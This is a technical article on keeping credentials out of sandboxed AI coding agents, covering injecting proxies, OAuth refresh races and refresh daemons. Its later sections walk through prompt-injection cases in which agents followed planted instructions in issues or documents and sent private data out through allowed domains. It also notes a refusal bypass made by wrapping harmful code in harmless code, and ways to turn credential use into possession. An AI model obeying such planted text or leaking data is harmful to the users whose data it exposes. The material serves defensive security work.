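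PostgreSQL, MySQL and many other databases use their own protocols instead of HTTP. OpenShell relays this traffic without inspecting it, so a placeholder password would reach the database unchanged. Even if a proxy did inspect the traffic, it often couldn't swap in the real password, because with PostgreSQL's default login method the client uses the password to answer a challenge and never sends the password itself.

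This is a serious gap, since more than a quarter of the secrets in Apiiro's narrower count were database passwords. A developer can run a custom tool outside the sandbox, run a proxy there that supports the database's protocol, or give the agent a password with very limited access. A few databases accept queries over HTTPS, which an ordinary injecting proxy can handle. v0, Vercel's tool for building apps with AI, connects to the data platform Snowflake this way. Vercel's proxy identifies the sandbox's user and adds a fresh Snowflake credential for that user.

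Some services expect a key in the URL instead of a header. Telegram, for instance, puts a bot's token in the path of each request. OpenShell can replace placeholders in the path or a query parameter, but Docker's custom secrets work only in headers.

Replacing a placeholder in a request body is harder, because the proxy has to read the body, recognise its format, replace the value and correct the stated length. If the body is compressed, the proxy must unpack it first. It is also riskier, because the body may be a public comment, which would expose the credential. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Providers* ruled out changes to bodies. OpenShell now allows them for JSON, forms and plain text if the operator turns the feature on for that destination. Blaxel's *Proxy* describes a product that can add fields to the body as well as headers, but Blaxel doesn't yet recommend it for production use.

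When a proxy can't replace a placeholder, the safest response is to block the request and report an error. 21st.dev's proxy drops any request that still contains a recognisable placeholder after rewriting, and OpenShell does the same for placeholders it can't resolve. Neither proxy can find placeholders in traffic it doesn't decrypt.

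## Who should refresh an OAuth token, and how?

Many OAuth access tokens expire within hours, so some program has to use the refresh token to get new ones for the proxy while the agent is working. It is safest to have one program on the host do this for each login and to keep the refresh token out of the sandbox. If several programs refresh the same login independently, they can lock each other out.

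Firefly Engineering's *Authentication* describes a setup in which nothing refreshes the token. When Firefly's tool, forage-ctl, creates a sandbox, it can read Claude Code's access token from a Mac's keychain and pass it in as an environment variable. The token lasts about eight hours and nothing in the container can renew it, so a long session ends in authentication errors. Firefly prefers a token that lasts a year, which avoids the interruption, but anyone who steals it may be able to use it for months.

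### The refresh exchange

A refresh is a single HTTP request to the authorization server. Under the OAuth standard, Hardt's *RFC 6749 OAuth 2.0* (2012), it looks like this, with `R1` in place of a real refresh token:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=refresh_token&refresh_token=R1
```

If the server accepts `R1`, it returns a new access token and sometimes a new refresh token:

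```
{
  "access_token": "A2",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "R2"
}
```

`expires_in` is the access token's lifetime in seconds, counted from when the server generated the response. If the response contains a new refresh token, the client must discard the old one. The server may revoke the old token, but the standard doesn't require it.

A client can ask for an access token with a narrower scope than the original login, but never a wider one. A program on the host could therefore keep a refresh token with a broad scope and use it to get narrower access tokens for the agent.

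Some OAuth clients, such as web servers, can keep a secret and must prove their identity when they refresh a token. A program that runs on developers' laptops usually can't keep a secret, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract it. Such a program is called a public client, and someone who steals its refresh token may need nothing else to get new access tokens.

The server returns the same error, `invalid_grant`, whether a refresh token has expired, has been revoked or belongs to another client, so the error code alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

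### How two copies of a login destroy each other

Refresh token rotation is a defence against theft. At each refresh, the server issues a new refresh token, invalidates the old one and records the link between them. If a thief copies a refresh token, `R1`, and both the thief and the owner try to use it, the second to try will send a token that the server has already replaced.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, explains that the server cannot tell whether the thief or the owner sent the old token, so it revokes the active refresh token. This stops the thief but forces the owner to log in again. For public clients, the document requires either rotation or refresh tokens that work only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key.

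The same defence can lock out a developer even when nobody has stolen a token. Suppose a developer logs in at 9:00 and copies the credential file into two containers. Access tokens last 60 minutes, and the server rotates refresh tokens and detects reuse.

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The developer logs in and copies the file | Both containers have access token `A1` and refresh token `R1` |
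| 9:55 | Container 1 sends `R1` | The server issues `A2` and `R2` and invalidates `R1` |
| 9:58 | Container 2 sends `R1` | The server detects reuse, returns `invalid_grant` and revokes `R2` |
| 10:00 | `A1` expires | Container 2 loses access |
| 10:50 | Container 1 sends `R2` | The server returns `invalid_grant` |
| 10:55 | `A2` expires | Container 1 loses access too |

Container 1 works for almost an hour after the mistake, which makes the cause harder to find. It could also lose access at 9:58 if the server revokes `A2` along with `R2`.

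Servers handle this differently. Django OAuth Toolkit, a library for building authorization servers, rotates refresh tokens by default but revokes all related tokens only if the operator turns on a setting. With that setting off, container 2 would fail to refresh, but container 1 would keep working. A server without rotation would let both containers refresh with `R1` while it remained valid.

Two processes on one machine can cause the same failure if both read `R1` before either has saved `R2`. Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* relays a bug report about Claude Code 2.1.222 and 2.1.226, in which several processes that shared a login to an MCP server started within seconds of each other. One refreshed successfully, another received `invalid_grant`, and every session then had to log in again. Aident also mentions older reports of similar failures with Claude account logins on macOS,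 Linux and Windows, though those logins may use different code. SAM's *The Rotating Token Race* describes the problem on a platform for managing coding agents, where two Codex sessions on one project shared a refresh token. These accounts show that the race happens in real use, but they don't show how often it happens.

### Sharing one credential file

OpenAI handles the race with a rule for users of Codex, its coding agent. Codex can save its login in a file called `auth.json`. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* says that only one machine, or one sequential series of jobs, may use a given copy of that file. Codex refreshes the tokens before a run if the last refresh was more than about eight days ago, and also when a service rejects a request with a 401 (failed authentication) error. Either way, it writes the new tokens back to the file.

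An automated job should copy the original file from a secret store only if the machine doesn't have one. Otherwise each job would overwrite the refreshed tokens with the old ones. On machines that exist for only one job, the job has to fetch the file, run Codex and then save the updated file, even if the run failed. If the save fails, the next job starts with an old file and may be unable to refresh the tokens.

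OpenAI suggests running a small weekly job to keep a rarely used login fresh. Because of the eight-day threshold, the job would normally refresh the tokens only every second week. On day 7 the last refresh is still recent enough, so Codex doesn't refresh until the job runs on day 14. This works as long as the server doesn't expire refresh tokens that go unused for two weeks.

Another OpenAI guide, *Authentication*, makes the one-machine rule easy to break. It gives commands for copying `auth.json` to a remote machine or into a Docker container when a browser login doesn't work there. A developer who does this and keeps using Codex on the laptop has two copies of one refresh token, as in the timeline above. The developer can instead log in separately from the container by entering a one-time code in a browser on another device. This gives the container its own refresh token, although commands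 in the container can still read it.

caw, the tool that shares agents' logins with containers, tries to keep the copies identical instead. It mounts the host's credential file in the container, copies it to the place where the agent looks for it, and runs a program that watches both files. When either one changes, the program copies the new contents to the other. A refresh in the container therefore updates the host's login, and the reverse.

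This helps when the two agents refresh at different times. It can't prevent two simultaneous refreshes, because the program copies a new token only after one agent has received and saved it. By then, the other may already have sent the old one. caw's manual lists this as a known limitation and tells users not to run the same login in two places at once.

caw also gives the container write access to the host's file. A hijacked agent can read the refresh token, and it can also replace the developer's login, for example with one for an account that the attacker controls. The developer's next prompts would then go through the attacker's account.

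### A refresh daemon, step by step

A daemon is a program that runs in the background. If one daemon on the host does all the refreshing for a login, the copies and the race disappear. It can be part of an injecting proxy or a separate program, and it works like this:

1. The developer logs in to the service for the daemon. The daemon saves the access token, the refresh token and the expiry time, which it calculates by adding `expires_in` to the time when it sent the request.
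2. When a request needs a token, the daemon checks the expiry time. If the access token has more than a minute or two left, the daemon uses it.
3. Otherwise, the daemon takes a lock for that account, which allows only one refresh at a time. It then reads the saved tokens again, because another request may have completed a refresh in the meantime.
4. If the access token still needs renewal, the daemon sends the refresh request.
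5. The daemon writes the new tokens and expiry time to a temporary file, forces the data onto the disk and renames the file over the old one. If the response contained no new refresh token, it keeps the current one.
6. The daemon releases the lock, and any waiting requests use the new access token.
7. If a service rejects the access token with a 401 error, the daemon refreshes and repeats the request once. If another request has already replaced the rejected token, the daemon repeats the request with the current one instead.
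8. If the authorization server returns `invalid_grant`, the daemon stops refreshing that account and asks the developer to log in again.

The developer's own tools must not also refresh this login. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the daemon its own login. A tool that only reads the current access token, as Firefly's does, can't cause a race because it never uses the refresh token.

Counting the token's lifetime from the time of the request in step 1 makes the calculated expiry slightly early, which is safer than slightly late. The host's and server's clocks also don't need to agree. But the daemon needs a clock that keeps running while a laptop sleeps, or it will treat an expired token as valid when the laptop wakes.

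The margin in step 2 has to cover the time a request takes to reach the service. *appam 0.1.1* (docs.rs), an open-source library that can log in to Codex, uses 60 seconds. A longer margin has very little downside when a token lasts an hour.

Reading the tokens again in step 3 is essential. Otherwise, a request that read `R1` before waiting for the lock would send `R1` after the server had replaced it, which the lock is meant to prevent.

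An ordinary lock is enough for a daemon that runs as one process. A hosted platform is harder because requests for one user's token may arrive on several servers at once. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) argues that such platforms should rely on a conditional write rather than a lock shared between servers. The database accepts a conditional write only if the record hasn't changed since the server read it, so a slow server can't overwrite a newer token with an older one. But two servers could still send the same refresh token to the authorization server before either writes to the database, so a server also needs to claim the refresh before it sends the token.

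Step 7 is still needed when tokens are renewed before expiry, because a service can reject a token early, for example after its owner revokes it. *Refresh Tokens*, a guide on oauth.com, describes the usual sequence, in which the service returns a 401 with the error `invalid_token` and the client refreshes the token and retries the request. A proxy can retry the request only if it has kept a copy of the body, which takes memory or disk space for a large upload.

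One retry after a refresh is enough. If the service rejects the new token too, expiry isn't the problem, and a daemon that kept trying could refresh in an endless loop. Refreshing also doesn't help when a token lacks permission for an action, because the new token can't have a wider scope than the one granted at login.

### What a crash does

Suppose the authorization server replaces `R1` with `R2`, and the daemon receives `R2` but crashes before it finishes step 5. The file on the host still contains `R1`. When the daemon restarts, it sends `R1`, as container 2 did in the timeline, and a server that detects reuse treats this as a possible theft and revokes the login.

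The rename in step 5 prevents a half-written file, but the daemon can still be left without a valid refresh token, because the server replaces `R1` before the daemon receives `R2`. A lost connection can have the same effect if the server completes the refresh but its response never arrives. The daemon then can't determine whether `R1` is still valid, so sending it again may fail. If it does, the developer has to log in again, which would have been necessary anyway.

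The daemon can make the gap between receiving new tokens and saving them very short by saving them before it does anything else, and by finishing any refresh in progress before it shuts down. The gap is much longer when Codex runs on a machine that exists for one job, because the refreshed file exists only on that machine until the job's last step saves it elsewhere. If the machine fails before that step, even an hour after the refresh, the new token is lost.

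`R1` would still work after the restart if the server kept the old refresh token valid for a while. A daemon's developer can't count on this, because RFC 6749 allows the server to revoke the old token but doesn't require it.

### When someone has to log in again

Besides crashes and races, expiry and revocation can also force a new login. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, and they allow servers to revoke them when the owner changes a password or logs out. A daemon therefore needs a way to prompt a person to log in again, which is awkward if the agent runs on a remote server without a browser.

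*Security*, written by the developer of agent-smith, describes one solution. Agent-smith runs agents on Kubernetes and sends its operator a link to a web form. The operator logs in to Claude in a browser, copies the resulting code and pastes it into the form, which accepts one submission and then closes. An earlier version gave the operator a full terminal in the browser, so anyone else who reached that address would have had one too.

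The system tries to log in with saved browser cookies before it contacts the operator. This is convenient but risky, because cookies for a company's single sign-on page may give access to far more than one OAuth token does. The documentation describes this login as part of the agent pod's startup, which suggests that the agent can reach the cookies. It also says that the pod's credential file only ever contains placeholders, but the login command run in the pod would ordinarily save real tokens. Running the login on the host would avoid both problems.

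### Getting the fresh token to the agent

The daemon can write a fresh access token to a file, supply it to programs on demand, or keep it on the host and add it to the agent's requests there.

Kubernetes has long used a rewritten mounted file to renew the short-lived tokens that let a pod call the Kubernetes API. A Kubernetes program on the same machine replaces each token before it expires, and the pod never receives the means to obtain a new one. These are not OAuth refresh tokens, but the work of refreshing an OAuth token can be divided the same way, with a program outside the container renewing the token and programs inside only having to reread the file.

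Docker has built something similar for Docker Agent, its agent program. According to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev, when the agent reaches its models through a gateway, a background routine refreshes a Docker token and writes it to a shared file.

The file should contain only the access token, unlike caw's mounted file, which also includes the refresh token. The daemon should mount the file's directory rather than the file itself, so that each replacement appears in the container.

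**Answering a request.** Here, the program in the sandbox asks for a token when it needs one. A Git credential helper can work this way, and so can Codex. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which documents the interface for building Codex into other applications, describes a mode called `chatgptAuthTokens` in which the host application supplies the tokens:

1. The host application logs in to ChatGPT and keeps the refresh token.
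2. It gives Codex an access token and the ID of the ChatGPT account.
3. When OpenAI's service returns a 401, Codex asks the host application for a new access token.
4. The host application refreshes and replies, and Codex repeats the original request.

Codex can't refresh tokens in this mode, so two sessions can share a login without racing to refresh it, as long as one host application serves both. *09 oauth and login*, the HexDocs documentation for a third-party Codex library, treats these external tokens as temporary, unlike the managed login that Codex saves in `auth.json`.

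OpenAI labels the mode experimental, and the host application has to opt in. The request for a new token times out after about ten seconds, which is long enough for a refresh but not for a person to log in. If the server has revoked the login, the host application should therefore return an error at once and contact the user separately.

Both the access token and the refresh token can stay on the host. The developer signs in outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds the current access token to each request. Docker Sandboxes offers this for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Droid. Docker says its proxy also refreshes the access token, so the agent needs neither token.

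| | Mounted file | Token on request | Both tokens on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a hijacked agent can copy** | The access token | The access token | Only a placeholder |
| **How long a copied credential works** | Until the access token expires or its owner revokes it | The same | It never works outside the proxy |
| **What the agent's program must support** | Reading the file again | A protocol for requesting tokens | The proxy and its certificate |
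| **What happens if the daemon stops** | The current token works until it expires | The current token works until it expires | Requests fail immediately |

Keeping both tokens on the host is the safest option, and a developer should choose it when the proxy supports the service. The other two are still much better than copying the refresh token into the sandbox. They suit programs that a proxy can't handle, such as those that accept only their server's own certificate.

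### When a client tries to refresh a placeholder

Many agents and MCP servers manage their own logins. They need a credential file to start, and they try to refresh the access token as the expiry time in that file approaches. If the sandbox has only placeholders, the client sends a placeholder refresh token. Unless the proxy intercepts the request, the authorization server returns `invalid_grant`, and the client may tell the user to log in again even though the host has a working login.

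A proxy that only changes headers can't fix this, because the refresh token travels in the body of the request. Docker's *Kits v2* describes a special rule for such logins. The kit names the host and path that the client uses to obtain tokens, and the proxy intercepts the responses from that address. A complete exchange could work as follows:

1. The client reads its credential file, which contains two placeholders and an expiry time.
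2. Shortly before that time, it sends the placeholder refresh token to the authorization server.
3. The proxy recognises the address and stops the request.
4. If the host's access token is close to expiry, the daemon refreshes it with the real refresh token and saves the result.
5. The proxy replies to the client with placeholders and the remaining lifetime of the real access token.
6. The client saves the placeholders and continues as if it had refreshed the login itself.

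The check in step 4 prevents multiple clients from each triggering a refresh. If the proxy instead forwarded every attempt with the real refresh token, two sandboxes could cause the same race on the host.

If a kit uses Docker's `passthrough` setting, the sandbox receives the real tokens, normally including the refresh token, so it could refresh them independently of the host. Docker's built-in agents no longer use the Kits v2 format, but according to Docker's current instructions, their OAuth tokens still stay on the host.

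The protection doesn't extend to agents from other developers, including modified versions of Docker's own. If someone logs in to such an agent inside the sandbox, the real token is stored there. In the Docker forum thread *OpenAI OAuth doesn't work in sbx*, a user describes signing in to OpenAI on the host, installing Codex and another agent, OpenCode, in a plain sandbox, and repeatedly getting the error "Invalid access token". The restriction could be the cause, because the user hadn't started from Docker's Codex sandbox, but the post doesn't confirm this.

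OneCLI, which makes a gateway for agents' credentials, instructs users to put an expiry date in the past in the placeholder file, so that the client tries to refresh immediately and the gateway can intercept the attempt. According to the instructions, the gateway injects credentials into requests and also "returns real credentials" when a client uses a placeholder. If this means the client receives a real access token, the client will probably save it in the sandbox. Users can check by looking at the token file after the first refresh.

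agent-smith takes the opposite approach. Its agents never refresh, and the proxy renews the real token on its own schedule. A date far in the future in the placeholder file is one way to keep a client from trying.

Some clients read data from an access token as well as sending it. The appam library extracts the ChatGPT account ID from the token and puts it in a separate header that OpenAI's service requires. This step would fail with an arbitrary placeholder, so the placeholder has to imitate the token's format and contain the right account ID. Codex's external mode avoids this problem because the host application supplies the ID separately.

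### Why a cached token can fail

A proxy can leave token refreshing to a tool on the host and run that tool's command to print the current token. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* recommends this for GitHub. Docker runs `gh auth token`, caches the output for 55 minutes by default, and then runs the command again.

The 55 minutes start when Docker runs the command, not when the service issued the token. Suppose another tool prints an access token that lasts 60 minutes and is already 20 minutes old:

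- At 11:40, the service issues the token.
- At 12:00, Docker runs the command and caches the token, which has 40 minutes left.
- At 12:40, the token expires, but Docker continues to add it to requests.
- At 12:55, the cache expires and Docker runs the command again.

Requests fail for the last 15 minutes of the cache period. In general:

```
minutes of failure = age when cached + cache time − token lifetime
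```

Here, that is 20 + 55 − 60 = 15. If the result is zero or less, no requests fail. With these settings, a token lasts the full 55 minutes only if it is at most five minutes old when Docker caches it.

Docker's `--refresh` option can shorten the cache time. With a 30-minute cache, Docker would replace the token in the example when it was 50 minutes old, before it could fail. But a token that was already 45 minutes old when cached would still fail for the last 15 minutes before Docker replaced it. The cache time is safe only if it is no longer than the shortest remaining lifetime of any token the command can return.

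`--refresh on-demand` avoids the problem by running the command each time the proxy needs the credential. This is slower, and it works only if the tool renews an old token before printing it. Docker uses this setting by default for custom secrets. A daemon that refreshes the token itself can cache it more precisely, because it receives `expires_in` with the token.

For `gh`, the default 55-minute cache is usually harmless because a GitHub login can stay valid for months. But if the developer revokes the token and logs in again, the proxy may keep sending the old token until the cache expires.

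A sandbox is more likely to end up with a stale token if the developer saves the token itself instead of a command. When a developer changes a secret that applies to all sandboxes, existing sandboxes keep the old value until the developer recreates them. A script that saved a new access token every hour would have to save it for each sandbox by name, because only those changes take effect immediately.

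In Docker's cloud sandboxes, the proxy can't run a command on the developer's machine to get a new token. Docker instead offers a setting that runs the command once and uploads the result as a fixed secret, so a one-hour token stops working within the hour. Docker's cloud service also supports an OAuth login for OpenAI, which suits a long session better than a copied access token.

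## What can go wrong when an agent can use a credential it cannot read?

Even if an agent never sees a credential, text written by a stranger can lead it to make any request that the broker will carry out with that credential. The agent might copy private files to a public page, delete data or run up a bill, and the service would treat every request as coming from the credential's owner.

### What the attacker loses and keeps

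Infisical's documentation includes a sample command that checks which GitHub account is in use. The sandbox sends only a placeholder credential, but a comment beside the command reads, "GitHub still answers as you."

Hiding the token stops an attacker from using it on another machine, after the sandbox closes, or outside the broker's rules. But an attacker inside the running sandbox can still perform any operation that the broker will forward.

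Suppose the developer's token can read and write 40 repositories, the bug is in one of them, `example/app`, and the proxy checks only the domain of each request:

| Request from the sandbox | Needed for the bug fix? | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code in `example/app` | Yes | Adds the token |
| Push a branch to `example/app` and open a pull request | Yes | Adds the token |
| Read the private repository `example/payroll` | No | Adds the token |
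| Post a payroll file in a public issue | No | Adds the token |
| Overwrite a branch in any of the 40 repositories | No | Adds the token |
| Send the placeholder to an attacker's server | No | Refuses the request |

If we count only reading, pushing and opening pull requests, the proxy permits 3 × 40 = 120 combinations of operation and repository. The task needs three of them, and the proxy blocks none of the other 117. The count is crude because the payroll repository may matter more than all the others together. The proxy decrypts every request, so it could check the repository's name in the path, but a rule that matches only `api.github.com` ignores the path.

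### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers in the 1970s.

At Tymshare, the operating system let a compiler write to its own directory to record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

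Hardy considers making the compiler check the file names but finds no check that works. Users had good reasons to name files in other directories, the compiler's directory held other sensitive files, and some people were entitled to write there. The debugging output code was correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its user and its own permission, and it could not specify to the operating system which one to use for a given file.

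An injecting proxy is in a similar position. The sandbox requests an operation, and the proxy adds the credential that authorizes it. If the agent requests `example/payroll` because it found the name in a stranger's bug report, the stranger is using the developer's access, and the proxy cannot detect this from the request. The agent is also a confused deputy, because it uses the developer's access while acting on text from both the developer and strangers.

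Tymshare first tried a new system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using. An agent can't do this reliably, because it would have to know whose wishes it is carrying out, and a successful prompt injection confuses it about that. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology doesn't distinguish between instructions and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's David C as advising developers to reduce the risk and impact instead of hoping for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

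Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user without access to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it. The closest equivalent for the bug-fix task is a token that covers only `example/app`. The bug report could still mention the payroll repository, but the token would not give the agent access to it.

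Capabilities help less when the task needs access to both private and public material. An agent that needs to read a private repository and write to a public one can still copy private material into the public one.

### Private data through authorised calls

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, demonstrated this kind of copying with GitHub's official MCP server. The demonstration account had a public repository and several private ones, and the server gave Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, tools for working with all of them.

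1. The researchers, playing an outsider, opened an issue in the public repository. It posed as a suggestion to give the project's author more recognition.
2. The account's owner asked Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude read the issue, followed its instructions and used the server's tools to read the private repositories.
4. Claude then opened a pull request in the public repository. It contained information about the private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

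The attack did not require a stolen token or a flaw in the server's code. The account had permission to make every call in the attack, so a broker that held the account's token and checked only the domain would have forwarded them all.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The demonstration shows the attack working on Claude 4 Opus, a recent model at the time, but doesn't include a success rate.

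In the blog post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison (2025) calls the case a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. GitHub supplied all three, so a firewall that blocked every domain except GitHub's would not have stopped the attack.

### What GitHub has changed since

In August of that year, GitHub (2025) began to scan for secrets in the inputs of tool calls that its remote MCP server receives for public repositories. By default, it blocks a call if it finds one, though most users can override the block. This could stop an agent from posting an API key, but it wouldn't recognise other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

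In December, GitHub (2025) announced a filter, on by default, that removes text a human reader wouldn't see, such as invisible characters and hidden HTML. The filter would help against instructions like the ones Guan concealed from Copilot's users, but it probably wouldn't have helped here, because the issue's instructions were in ordinary text.

The same release introduced lockdown mode, an option that hides text in public repositories if its author doesn't have permission to push code there. This would probably have stopped the demonstration by keeping the outsider's issue from reaching Claude. A server change can therefore close this route, although Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub couldn't resolve the problem that way. But lockdown mode also blocks bug reports from strangers, which a maintainer may well want the agent to read, and it lets through whatever collaborators write, including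 text they paste from elsewhere.

Aikido, a security company, reports that in versions of the server up to 1.0.2, the mode's check for push access could give the wrong result and let outsiders' text through. Version 1.0.3 fixed this.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) found the opposite problem in a hands-on test. The tester tried to read two issues in a repository where they weren't a collaborator. The server returned an error for both because the tester's token didn't have permission to look up each issue author's access. The tester believed that a collaborator had written one of the issues. Refusing when in doubt is safer, but it makes lockdown mode a poor fit for developers who want an agent to read the issues of somebody else's project.

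These changes didn't end the problem. In July 2026, Noma Labs disclosed GitLost, a vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents automatically on events in a repository. According to GitGuardian, the vulnerable workflow could read both public issues and the organisation's private repositories. A crafted issue got the agent to retrieve private information despite guardrails meant to prevent it. GitGuardian calls the case "a blast radius without a stolen secret". GitHub says lockdown mode also works in these workflows and protects against hostile issues of this kind.

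### The Claude Cowork case

Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine on the user's computer to run the code that Claude writes. The user chooses a folder to share with the virtual machine, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and an allowlist blocks most of the internet. The allowlist had to include `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs Anthropic's API, and that entry alone was enough for an attacker to take the user's files.

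The weakness was older than Cowork. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found it in the code-running feature of Claude's chat service. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that the default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed `api.anthropic.com`. Customers can upload files to their Anthropic accounts at that address, and the API key in the request determines which account receives them.

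Rehberger planted instructions and his own API key in a document. When a user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. Claude often refused when it saw a key in plain text, but Rehberger got around this by surrounding the harmful code with harmless code.

He reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and said it should not have closed the report.

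Cowork launched in January 2026 with the same weakness. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its demonstration, the victim shared a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file that posed as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. The file also contained instructions hidden in tiny white text. When the victim asked Cowork to analyse the folder, Claude uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

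The main demonstration used Claude Haiku. In a different test, PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5, which is known to be more resistant, to send out customer records. At the time, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

Anthropic later explained that Cowork's proxy checked where the request was going and let it through because `api.anthropic.com` was on the allowlist. The virtual machine contained Claude's code as designed, and the user's own credentials never left the keychain. But keeping those credentials out of the sandbox couldn't stop an attacker from bringing in a different credential.

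Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction in October, suggesting that Claude be limited to the logged-in user's account. Anthropic says its servers couldn't make this check because requests from Cowork look the same as those from any other API customer.

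The type of injecting proxy could affect the outcome of an attack like this. The upload contains no placeholder, so a proxy that only replaces placeholders might forward the attacker's key unchanged. A proxy that overwrites the whole authentication header, as Docker's does for its built-in services, should send the files to the user's own account instead, if the attacker's key is in that header. Nobody seems to have published a test of either.

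### Every function behind an allowed domain

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because an allowed domain gives the sandbox access to every function the domain offers. It had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. When it allowed `api.anthropic.com` so that Cowork could reach its model, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Besides serving code, GitHub's API at `api.github.com` accepts public comments, creates text snippets that anyone can read, and changes repository settings. It can also set up a webhook, which makes GitHub send a message to an address of the user's choice whenever something happens in a repository. An agent whose token has enough permissions could use a webhook to make GitHub send data to a domain that the sandbox's firewall blocks. Anthropic warns operators to make sure that an agent with permissive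 credentials for an allowed domain can't use that domain to trigger other network requests or send data out.

Allowing a domain for downloads often allows uploads too. npm's public registry, for example, accepts new packages at the same address that serves existing ones. An attacker who supplied a login for their own npm account could get an agent to publish private files there as a package. Rehberger suspected that other domains on Claude's default list were open to similar attacks, though he demonstrated only the one against Anthropic's API.

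### How use can become possession

A hijacked agent may also be able to use a credential it cannot read to get one it can. This can happen if a service sends the original credential back, stores it as ordinary content or issues a new one.

Some services repeat part of a request in their response. Debugging endpoints do this on purpose, and some error pages do it by accident. If the response repeats the header that the proxy added, the agent can read the real credential. According to Varlock's documentation, *Credential proxy*, its proxy is guaranteed to send a secret only to the hosts its user has chosen, but it can't stop those hosts from sending the secret back.

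Varlock searches responses for real credentials and replaces them with placeholders, but it describes this as an extra layer of defence, not a security boundary. It finds only exact copies, and only in uncompressed text of up to 2 MB. A sandboxed program can request a compressed response, which Varlock doesn't search. Varlock says that real APIs rarely return credentials, and it advises users to trust a secret only to hosts that won't return it. The proxy described in fnox's *Credential proxy* also replaces secrets that a service returns.

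The danger of stored content comes from the replacement of placeholders. One version of Docker's instructions for custom secrets says that the proxy replaces a placeholder wherever it appears in a request to a listed domain. If a proxy followed that rule for a note-taking service, a hijacked agent could recover the key:

1. The agent asks the service to create a note and puts the placeholder in its text.
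2. The proxy finds the placeholder and replaces it with the real key.
3. The service saves the note with the real key in it.
4. The agent reads the note back and has the key, unless the proxy also cleans the response.

If the note were public, an attacker could read it without the agent's help. This is an inference from Docker's written rule, and there seems to be no published case of such an attack on Docker Sandboxes. The attack would fail against a proxy that replaces placeholders only in headers, because the service would then save only the placeholder. Docker's built-in services shouldn't have this problem either, because the proxy writes the header for them without searching for a placeholder. A Hacker News commenter had a similar worry about a competing product, Deno Sandbox. They presumed that its proxy swaps in the real key regardless of the context in which the placeholder appears.

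Some file storage services save certain request headers with a file and return them when someone downloads it, so a proxy that replaces placeholders in any header could expose a credential this way. fnox can prevent this because each of its rules names the header where the secret belongs.

A credential could end up in stored content even when there is no attacker. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* gives the example of monitoring software that uploads a record of the agent's session, including its request headers. The record contains placeholders, and if a proxy replaced them during the upload, the log would contain real keys. microsandbox leaves replacement in request bodies off by default and can let a placeholder through as harmless text.

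A filter that searches responses for known secrets cannot catch newly created ones. For example, AWS has an API call that creates an access key and returns its secret half in the response. If the developer's credential permits this call, the agent can make it through the broker and receive the new key. That key works outside the sandbox and stays valid after the session, so the agent can bypass most of the broker's protection.

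An attacker may be able to gain access without receiving a secret from the agent. They can create a key pair on their own machine, keep the private key, and have the agent register the public key with a service. GitHub accepts such a key as a "deploy key", which gives whoever holds the private key access to one repository over SSH. A scanner that checks the request for secrets won't find one, because the request contains only the public key.

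### Damage without theft

Some attackers want to cause damage rather than steal anything, and a confused or overeager model can cause the same damage by mistake. In *Suggestion*, a request to the maintainers of GitHub's MCP server, L1AD counts 83 tools, including ones that delete files and merge pull requests. L1AD warns that a prompt-injected agent could delete files and that one stuck in a loop could create dozens of repositories or issues. GitHub's December announcement already mentions a read-only mode, so L1AD goes too far in claiming that only outside software can permit reading but forbid deletion. However, read-only mode would also stop the agent from opening the pull request its user wants.

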